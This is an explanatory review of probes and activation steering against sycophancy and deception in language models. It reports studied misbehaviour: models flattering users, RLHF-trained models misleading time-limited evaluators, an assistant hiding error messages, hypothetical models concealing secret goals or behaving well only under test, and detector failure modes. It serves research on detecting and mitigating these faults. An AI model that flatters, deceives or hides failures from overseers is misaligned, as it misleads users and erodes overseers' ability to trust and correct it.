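# Probes and Activation Steering Against Sycophancy and Deception in Language Models

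## Probes, steering and what it means not to rely on detected failures

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large corpus, then adjust it in post-training, which teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Some faults survive post-training or get worse during it. One is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Another is deception, which ranges from a single false statement that the model appears to disbelieve to a sustained effort to mislead someone.

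The usual defence against sycophancy and deception is to have people judge the model's outputs and to train on their judgements. Probes and activation steering work on the numbers inside the network instead. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to estimate whether an answer is, for example, sycophantic. Steering changes the numbers while the model runs, which changes what it writes. Both appeal to developers because they might work on failures that no human evaluator has spotted.

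### What a rater can penalise

The standard way of training on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks: it gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and in the common Bradley–Terry form the chance that a rater prefers y to y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then learns to write answers with high reward. KL regularisation, a training penalty for moving away from a reference model's output probabilities, keeps it from drifting too far. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known exact solution to this training problem:

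π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

Here π_base is the model before RLHF and β is how strongly training favours reward. Truth affects the formula only through the reward r, which penalises an error only as far as the raters penalised errors like it. Suppose the base model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and every agreeing answer earns one unit more reward than every correcting one. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, so the trained model agrees 73% of the time.

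Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled N replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the rest, so selecting by reward favoured correction on most prompts. Even so, a model actually trained with RLHF was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than its counterpart without RLHF. The bias towards agreement may not come entirely from human raters, since a reward model can also fail to recognise a good correction through its own error.

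Raters do contribute, partly because people like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 2,405 participants read replies from or chatted with sycophantic and non-sycophantic systems about personal conflicts, and rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality. They also called both kinds of system objective at the same rate, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), which suggests that many did not notice the difference. The participants were imagining or reliving their own disputes and were not trained raters, but developers also collect feedback from ordinary users.

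Raters also miss plain errors, and RLHF can make the errors easier to miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked evaluators to check the work of language models before and after RLHF, with three minutes for a reading-comprehension answer and ten for a program. On reading-comprehension questions that the model got wrong both times, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programming questions that it got wrong both times, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models barely improved at either task. Evaluators spent as long on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so carelessness does not explain the change. The time limits probably matter a good deal, though, and the models had only about seven billion parameters.

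More ratings would not solve this where the rater cannot see what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that tries to install software, fails, and hides the error message. A rater who takes a clean log as a good sign prefers this to an assistant that fails and shows the error. Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that in such settings, even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater over the behaviour that is best.

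OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, went wrong in much this way. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the combined changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline tests generally looked good and trial users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April, because people recognised the problem only after the model had reached the public.

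### Reading and altering activations

These language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in the experiments in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), each residual-stream activation contains 8,192 numbers. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can copy or change these numbers.

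A linear probe turns one activation into one score:

score = w·h + b

The activation is h, and w is a list of weights of the same length. To compute w·h, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The constant b sets where zero falls. The developer fits the probe by choosing w and b so that the scores separate two sets of labelled examples. If the probe is fitted to sycophancy, a positive score marks an answer as sycophantic and a negative score marks it as not sycophantic. An answer spans many tokens, so Ying and colleagues average its activations before scoring it.

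The weights w pick out a direction, meaning a vector in activation space along which a trait appears to vary. There is an even simpler way to find one, which is to subtract. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, takes 200 pairs of prompts for each trait and averages the differences:

d = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ is the activation on the prompt that has the property, aᵢ⁻ is the activation on the paired prompt that lacks it, and N is the number of pairs.

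Steering uses a direction to change behaviour:

h′ = h + αv

While the model runs, the developer adds the vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activation at some layer, and the later layers compute from the result, h′. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. The model's weights don't change, so the effect stops when the developer stops adding the vector.

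Combining the two formulas gives w·h′ + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v), so steering shifts the probe's score at that layer by a fixed amount, regardless of how the text changes. Researchers have to read the model's answers to tell whether it has become less sycophantic, because a lower sycophancy score after steering is not evidence of that. A direction that works well in a probe can also work poorly for steering. Ying and colleagues found a direction that tracked truth across many kinds of statement, but steering along it slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers. Directions specific to one kind of statement steered better.

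### Scoring a detector

A probe used as a detector flags outputs that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad outputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good outputs it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and cannot lower either.

Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is convenient because it does not depend on how common the failure is, but a detector with a high AUROC can still be wrong in most of its flags when the failure is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are sycophantic, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 sycophantic answers and 495 non-sycophantic ones, so fewer than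 one flag in six is right. The AUROC also depends on the choice of positive and negative examples, since a detector can separate two sets perfectly using a feature that has nothing to do with honesty.

### Independence in use, in construction and in validation

When someone proposes a remedy that does not rely on people detecting failures, the claim can concern three different stages of the work.

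A remedy is independent *in use* if nobody has to judge the output when the remedy runs. A fitted probe qualifies because it scores an answer whether or not a person could have seen anything wrong with it, and steering qualifies too. This independence is the main attraction of working with activations. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the Deception Team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, point out that if a model has a secret goal and always denies it, its outputs may contain no evidence of the goal. They expect that a model needs an internal representation of the truth to keep up such a story across many situations, and that a probe could detect this representation. Their argument is about what models probably need, and they list better validation of probes among the open problems.

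A remedy is independent *in construction* if building it required no caught failures, meaning real sycophantic or deceptive outputs that an evaluator noticed and labelled. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) proposes a reward penalty meant to work even when users don't notice sycophancy, but the probe behind it has to learn from answers already labelled sycophantic or not. Labelled answers need not be caught failures, because developers can stage examples by instructing or pressuring the model, or by writing them by hand. One common form is the instruction pair, in which one prompt asks for honesty and the other for deception, producing contrasting activations. Developers who stage examples don't have to catch failures, but they still have to know in advance which failure to stage.

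Finally, a remedy would be independent *in validation* if people could know that it works without testing it on labelled failures. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that evaluating a detector of strategic deception requires examples confidently labelled as deceptive or honest, which researchers currently lack because the label depends on what the model believes and intends. The paper does not predict that detectors built on simple cases will fail on serious ones, and they may well work. But a developer who cannot check this has weak grounds for taking an expensive step, such as pausing a deployment, on a detector's evidence alone.

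A remedy can run without anyone detecting failures, yet still depend on detected failures when researchers build or test it. Nobody has to judge sycophancy while Papadatos and Freedman's penalty runs, but they needed labelled answers to build it and a separate measurement of sycophancy to show that it helped. Even a method built without detected failures can need them for testing. Anthropic researchers built a probe from just two staged lines, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is helpful. It reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. When Wen and colleagues tried an adapted version on programs that ordinary RLHF had made misleading, it did about as well as guessing. They could tell only because they had an independent record of which programs were wrong. That record didn't show whether the model believed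 the programs were correct, so some of the missed cases may have been honest errors, with no internal sign of deceit to find.

### Sycophancy, lies and strategic deception

For probes, a lie is a statement that contradicts what the model appears to believe. A wrong answer that the model appears to believe is an error. Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Lies, strategic deception and sycophancy only partly overlap. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, though it otherwise answers Canberra, the reply is sycophantic and a lie, but it need not be part of a plan. Lavish praise for a weak poem is sycophantic but may not contradict anything the model believes. A model that misleads an overseer by leaving things out can deceive strategically without saying anything false.

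Smith and colleagues set sycophancy aside because people can measure it from behaviour. Ying and colleagues measure it by asking a model a science question, asking again with a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular answer, and checking whether the model switches to that answer. This kind of comparison could miss strategic deception, because a deceptive model might behave well whenever it recognises a test. Evidence that a tool reduces sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that it would detect such a model.

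Even findings about other kinds of lies do not consistently apply to sycophancy. When Ying and colleagues fitted probes to true and false statements of fact, logic or fiction, the probes did barely better than chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Performance rose again when one probe was fitted to all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies. Pandey found much more in common between sycophancy and judging false statements. In twelve open-weight models, many of the same attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) ranked highest for both, with a median overlap of 67%. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed factual accuracy, which went from 69% to 70%.

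These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the measurements come from different moments. Pandey compares prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right, measuring just before the model answers. The probes in the other study score the model's own reply. A model could represent a user's mistake much as it represents any false statement, yet represent its own false reply differently. Shared heads can also write along different directions. When Pandey tested agreement on contested opinions, which have no factual answer, overlapping heads wrote along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for factual error.

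Sycophancy also seems to consist of several separable behaviors. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each behavior without affecting the others. A steering vector that removes flattery may therefore leave a model just as ready to agree with a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

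## Where the training examples come from

According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), developers can train a linear probe on tens to hundreds of labelled examples, which are almost always synthetic (written for the purpose by a person or another language model). It is less clear whether any of the examples have to be failures that someone caught. The table lists six sources, starting with the one that depends most on caught failures.

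| Source of examples | What a person has to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real outputs that someone reviewed | Which outputs are failures | Reviewers' time, above all when failures are rare |
| Written sycophantic and honest answers | What a bad and a good answer to each question would be | Hundreds of question-and-answer pairs |
| Instruction pairs | Which kind of deception to ask for | Two prompts and a list of simple facts |
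| Opposing system prompts | How to describe the trait | Generated answers and a judge to filter them |
| Directions borrowed from roles | Which role might counteract the failure | Little, if a library of roles exists, plus test questions for tuning |
| No labels | How to put a question so that it has two opposite answers | Little labour, but a real risk of finding the wrong property |

### Reviewed outputs

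Suppose a developer wants 100 sycophantic answers from a model that is sycophantic in 1% of conversations. Reviewers would have to read about 10,000 conversations, and more if they miss some of the sycophantic answers. They would probably miss subtle sycophancy more often than obvious sycophancy, so a probe trained on the answers they found would learn mostly from the obvious cases.

Probes work very well when they are trained on labelled examples of the exact failure. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the remaining 20%. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. This is close to a best case, because the training and test answers came from the same scenarios, so a probe could have relied partly on features of the scenario. The researchers collected the answers by putting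 Google's Gemma 2 9B into scenarios that involve deception, rather than by finding failures in ordinary use. Labelling such answers also requires some evidence of what the model believes, which the MASK benchmark gets by questioning the model with and without pressure to lie.

Developers can use another language model to label the responses. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a language-model judge sorted a model's responses into sycophantic, non-sycophantic and neither. The researchers then kept removing the longest and shortest examples from each class until the average lengths matched, because a direction built from the raw examples might have tracked length. Using a judge reduces the work of reviewing, but the judge will mislabel any failure it cannot recognise.

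Real conversations are often more useful for testing a probe than for training it. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) estimate whether a conversation is high-stakes, and were trained only on examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers then tested them on several outside datasets, including medical conversations and other text written by people. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers checked some of its labels by hand.

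### Written answers

Researchers can use the question itself to label examples of sycophancy. The prompt states the user's opinion and offers answers A and B, one of which matches that opinion. The researcher adds each answer in turn, runs the model on both versions and records the activations. Researchers therefore don't need to find cases where the model chooses the sycophantic answer itself.

Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), works this way. The direction is the average difference between the activations on the sycophantic and the honest answers. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a version of the method as a comparison, taking the activations from the second-to-last token and rescaling the average difference to length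 one. For longer answers, Rimsky and colleagues use a rubric that scores from 0 to 10 how far an answer puts the user's beliefs ahead of honesty and accuracy.

If the sycophantic answer in written pairs were usually option A, the resulting direction would partly represent the letter. Models can strongly favour one letter, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93% bias towards A for Gemma 2 27B on one set of philosophy questions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes one direction built from 450 pairs of answers and another from 300 questions in Rimsky and colleagues' set, with the letters balanced. The two directions had a cosine similarity of between 0.89 and 0.96 on every model tested, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. So the direction doesn't depend much on which set of questions the researcher picks. But both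 sets use lettered answers, so their agreement is not evidence that either direction covers other forms of sycophancy, such as lavish praise for a weak poem.

Papadatos and Freedman fitted their probe to four datasets, two with multiple-choice questions and two with open-ended ones, so that it would also cover longer answers. Labeling the open-ended answers takes more work because there are no letters to match. On multiple-choice questions, a model might be labeled "sycophantic" for picking the user's answer when it holds the same view.

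### Opposing instructions

Researchers can use an instruction pair to get contrasting examples without writing any bad answers. Natarajan and colleagues started from two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other telling it to pretend to be a deceptive person doing the same. They placed the same factual statement after both prompts, so the difference in activations came from the instruction. A list of about 200 facts was enough.

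The person still has to decide what kind of deception to ask for, and most of the useful human knowledge goes into that decision. Natarajan and colleagues had a language model write 23 prompt pairs, 16 for particular kinds of deception (such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth) and seven for behaviour that isn't deceptive. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

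Chen, Arditi and colleagues turned this approach into a general procedure in 2025, and called the resulting directions persona vectors. The procedure starts from a description of a trait and works for sycophancy as well as for traits such as humour or pessimism. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, give the steps as they applied them to seven traits:

1. Describe the trait and its opposite. For sycophancy, the opposite was candour.
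2. Write system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. One side tells the model to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear, even at the expense of accuracy. The other side asks for the opposite. Wu and Henriksson used five wordings for each side.
3. Put the same questions to the model under both sets of prompts. They used 20 questions chosen to bring out the trait.
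4. Have a separate language model score every answer out of 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. Keep only answers that reach 50 on both.
5. Run the model on each remaining answer and average its activations over the tokens of the answer, separately at each layer.
6. Average these over all the answers on each side, and subtract one average from the other.

In symbols, the persona vector at a given layer is

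v = (1/N⁺) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/N⁻) Σ hⱼ⁻

where hᵢ⁺ is the average activation for one answer that shows the trait, hⱼ⁻ is the same for an answer that shows the opposite, and N⁺ and N⁻ are the numbers of answers left on each side. The two numbers can differ because the judge may reject more answers on one side. If activations had only three entries, and the averages were (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for sycophantic answers and (0.5, 0.5, 1.4) for candid ones, the persona vector would be (1.5, 0, −0.4). The second entry drops out because it is the same on both sides.

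None of these steps uses a failure that happened in deployment. A person supplies the description, and language models can do nearly everything else, so adding a trait takes little work. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used a version with 40 questions and three answers to each, for eight traits associated with users in crisis.

The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of answers, whether or not it belongs to the trait. Sycophantic answers may also have longer or more excited sentences, and the vector would include those differences too. Wu and Henriksson found a possible sign of this when they used persona vectors to steer models answering school questions. In many cases, especially with the small model Qwen3-4B, steering towards a trait and steering towards its opposite both made the answers worse. They concluded that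 persona vectors often disturb a model more than they control its style. However, they used a single steering strength throughout, which may have been too high for the small model, since the larger Qwen3-32B showed no significant change in quality.

A judge that keeps only answers that clearly show the trait will tend to keep blatant flattery and may discard the mild, plausible kind that would be hardest to notice in use.

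### Roles borrowed from elsewhere

Some directions come from work that was not about sycophancy or deception. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) set out to map the characters a language model can play. They used a language model to help draw up 275 roles, wrote five system prompts for each and asked 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge marked whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role with at least ten suitable answers, they averaged the activations into a role vector. The full set of role vectors took 330,000 answers per model, but anyone can now reuse it.

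Kelkar and colleagues took the vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate and subtracted the vector for the model's ordinary manner. Steering with the resulting vectors achieved 68% of a purpose-built vector's reduction in sycophancy in one model and 98% in the other. The purpose-built vector had needed about 2,000 labelled pairs. The researchers did not have to stage sycophancy to extract the role vectors, but they did use sycophancy questions to set the steering strength. They also had to guess which roles would help, and the names were not fully reliable guides. Steering towards Scientist reduced sycophancy in one model, while steering away from it did so in the other, so a developer would have needed labelled questions to know which way to steer.

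### Contrast-consistent search

A more ambitious approach is to find the model's own representation of truth without labeling statements as true or false. A developer could then look for cases where the model's output contradicts that representation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false.

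They begin with yes-or-no questions and do not supply the answers. From "Are cats mammals?" they make two texts, x⁺, which ends with "Yes", and x⁻, which ends with "No". They record the model's activation on each. The most obvious difference between the two groups is the last word, so they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. They fit the probe by making this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

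[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Neither is enough alone, as a few possible outputs for the cat question make clear:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
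| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe that always gives 0.5 satisfies the first term perfectly, and one that classifies everything as false does well on the second. To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the top row this gives 0.85, so the answer is yes. The bottom row has the same loss and gives the opposite answer. The method can therefore separate the questions into two groups but cannot identify which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set, which requires labels. They also sketched a way to choose without labels.

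Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe fitted with labels gave 83.7%. Another test used prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, to induce further mistakes. This seriously misled only UnifiedQA, whose accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the activations contained correct answers that the outputs did not, which is what a lie detector would need.

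### Other features that fit the loss

The rule that CCS relies on holds for many properties besides truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this with a short construction in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. A probe can be built from any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. The probe outputs p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 if the question has the property, and swaps the two values if it doesn't. The loss is exactly zero in both cases, though the probe has nothing to do with truth.

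The proof doesn't show whether a linear probe would learn such a property in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They gave DeepMind's Chinchilla model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with "Banana" added to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two simpler label-free methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted the added word perfectly. When the prompts included a character's opinion on whether the review was positive, the probes predicted that opinion. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answer, but the label-free methods had found a more prominent feature.

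Alice's case matters most for sycophancy because a user who volunteers an opinion adds this kind of feature to the prompt. A label-free probe might then detect the user's opinion in conversations where the developer needs to know the model's. Farquhar and colleagues caution that their probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs and might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, which would be no more useful to a developer.

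Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that adding more rules of logic would help, because a capable model needs to represent other people's beliefs, which can be as consistent as its own. Burns had suggested that only a few features would look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect far too many to list, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

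### Replies and newer methods

One reply was to remove the distracting features before searching. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito and colleagues group similar pairs of activations into clusters and subtract each cluster's averages, which should largely remove differences such as that between "banana" and "shed".

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, looked instead at why CCS works when it does. They found that the second term in the loss pulls the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot. This is useful because a pair's scores can be consistent without being informative. Scores of 0.01 and −0.01 cancel just as well as 3 and −3, but may be noise, whereas the larger scores clearly separate the pair. They therefore look for directions where the sums are small compared with the spread of the activations.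 This turns the search into an eigenproblem, a standard calculation with an exact solution. The original CCS could give different probes from different random starting points, and on one dataset its accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

The new version is about as accurate as CCS and more stable. It also produces numbers that help show whether a dataset isolates a single contrast, and the datasets on which CCS was unreliable did not. Researchers can use these numbers to spot such datasets, but if a dataset isolates the wrong contrast, the calculation will return that contrast.

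Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the probe and searched for the labels themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, starts with a few examples labelled at random, typically eight. It then adds and revises labels to raise a score:

score = α · (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. Marking two different answers to the same sum as true would be a contradiction. Training on the resulting labels matched training on correct labels for mathematical solutions and common misconceptions. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which answer was more helpful and harmless. The labels could presumably also train a probe, but the researchers did not test this.

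They also built a task to make the method fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. So the method can bring out a concept that the model already associates with the task, but it cannot learn which concept the developer has in mind.

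In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several alternatives under harder conditions, including a variant of Wen, Ankner and colleagues' method that takes less compute. In one test, each method had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two candidates, and the prompt showed a character agreeing with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two, which suggests that agreement is an especially strong distraction. They also tried Laurito and colleagues' clustering on some of the tests and did not think the results changed their conclusions.

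Another test, on rare failures, was to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. Every method that learned from those examples had an AUROC of 0.75 or less. The best result, 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, came from a probe fitted with labels for a much easier task, judging whether one number is larger than another. With the 8B version, the same approach reached only 0.67, so it is not dependable either. Still, those labels cost almost nothing and don't require finding any malicious commands.

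Canavan and colleagues worry most that a label-free probe could learn the wrong property without anyone noticing until it caused serious harm. This risk arises because label-free methods are most attractive where people cannot check the answers.

### Failures nobody has named

Written answers, instruction pairs and persona vectors all let a developer fit a probe without first catching the model failing, provided that someone can name the failure and deliberately produce examples of it. This is easy for many failures. Sycophancy, for example, already had a name and public test questions before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, so the company could have produced examples without waiting for users to complain.

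The requirement is weaker for lies because the developer has to name only truth. A truth probe could therefore, in principle, flag a lie told for a purpose that nobody had imagined. But it would have to work on unfamiliar lies, and Ying and colleagues' truth probes barely worked on sycophantic ones. A truth probe also has nothing to score when a model misleads by omission.

For other failures, the requirement is a serious limit. As *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, probing can identify only concepts that researchers were already looking for and have defined well enough to build a dataset. CCS has the same limit to a lesser degree, because someone has to construct its positive and negative cases. A developer can check for more failures by making vectors for a long list of traits, as Lu and colleagues did for 240 traits. This is feasible, but it only helps if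 the failure resembles a trait on the list.

The alternative is to find the directions first and name them afterwards. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) takes many answers to the same prompt and looks for the main ways their style varies inside the model, without labels or a list of traits. A language model then proposes a name for each direction. These names can sound right and be wrong, so the researchers checked them in a two-phase study with people. The method concerns style rather than deception, and it would probably miss a failure that appears in one answer in ten thousand. Even if it picked up such a failure, a person would still have to recognise that one end of an unfamiliar direction was a failure.

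## Fitting a probe from paired instructions

Probes built from instruction pairs show what a developer can achieve using only staged examples. Natarajan and colleagues fitted thousands of these probes, mostly to Google's Gemma 2 9B, and tracked which choices made a difference.

### The recipe

1. Write two system prompts. The default pair tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, or a deceptive person, making statements about the world.
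2. Take a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." Place it after each prompt as if the model had written it.
3. Run the model on both versions and record the residual-stream activation at every token of the statement. Natarajan and colleagues settled on layer 20, about halfway through the model.
4. Drop the last five tokens and average the activations that remain.
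5. Rescale each entry so that it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the training examples.
6. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which of the two prompts came before the statement.

About 200 statements give about 400 activations, half from each prompt. Nobody has to label them, because the researchers know which prompt they used.

Logistic regression turns a probe's score into a probability:

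P(deceptive prompt | h) = σ(w·h + b)

As before, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting finds the w and b that give high probability to the correct prompts, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because each activation has several thousand entries and there are only about 400 examples, so many different directions would separate the training set perfectly. The penalty favours one with small weights.

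The model never tells a lie of its own in this training set.

Natarajan and colleagues wanted the probe to learn the intention to deceive, so they dropped the last five tokens to stop before the fact was complete. In the blue whale sentence, if each word and the full stop count as one token, the cut leaves "The blue whale is the". A model instructed to deceive could still be about to write "smallest". Once "largest" appears, the statement is true despite the instruction, and the activation may represent that truth, or its clash with the instruction, instead of an intention to deceive.

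The pairing already partly serves this purpose. Since the same sentence follows both prompts, its truth alone cannot indicate which prompt came first. A fixed cut of five tokens is also crude, because some sentences are clearly true or false before that point. The researchers compared five ways of choosing tokens and found that the choice hardly affected performance, but none of the five simply kept the whole statement. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how much harm including the last few tokens would do.

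### A worked example

Two entries per activation are enough to show the arithmetic. The simplest probe uses the difference of means, the same subtraction that produces a persona vector. Suppose that the average is (1, 0) after the honest prompt and (3, 1) after the deceptive one. Then

w = (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1)

The point halfway between the two averages is (2, 0.5), and its score is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5. We can use 4.5 as the threshold, which is the same as setting b to −4.5 and flagging anything above zero. A new answer at (2.5, 1.5) scores 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 6.5, which is above 4.5, so the probe flags it.

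Suppose the second entry mostly tracks whether the model is playing a role, which it does a little more after the deceptive prompt. A harmless short story might sit at (1, 3). Its first entry equals the honest average, but its score is 2 + 3 = 5, so the probe flags it too. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe from the default pair made this kind of mistake, flagging many innocuous pieces of fiction.

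Logistic regression can do better here because it accounts for how much each entry varies within a group. If the second entry varied widely among both honest and deceptive examples, the fit would tend to give it less weight. With a direction of (2, 0.25), for instance, the midpoint threshold is 4.125. The probe still flags the answer at (2.5, 1.5), which scores 5.375, but not the story, which scores 2.75. But if role-playing varies in the training examples only because the prompts differ, logistic regression can't learn to ignore it.

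The choice between the two methods can affect a probe's performance considerably. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained both kinds of probe on staged lies and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B in the Convincing Game, where a model tries to convince a user of something false about itself. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.76 at an early layer and 0.84 at a later one, compared with 0.62 and 0.44 for the difference of means. Ying and colleagues chose logistic regression after comparing it with the difference of means and a third linear method.

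### How much the prompts matter

Natarajan and colleagues compared 2,000 probes, varying the prompt pair, training facts, token choice and layer. Besides the pairs for particular kinds of deception, they had a language model write 34 pairs that varied only the framing, such as "Always tell the truth" against "Always tell lies". The sets of facts ranged from simple comparisons to chains of inference, with a control that had no facts. They then measured how much of the variation in AUROC was associated with each choice, and did the same on Llama 3.3 70B.

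| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each setting. On Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, all from the middle or later part of the model. If they had also tried the first few layers, the choice of layer would probably have had a much larger share.

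Natarajan and colleagues take the gap between prompts and facts as a sign that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than the content of what the model says. They may be right, but the design would produce a small share for facts even if they were wrong.

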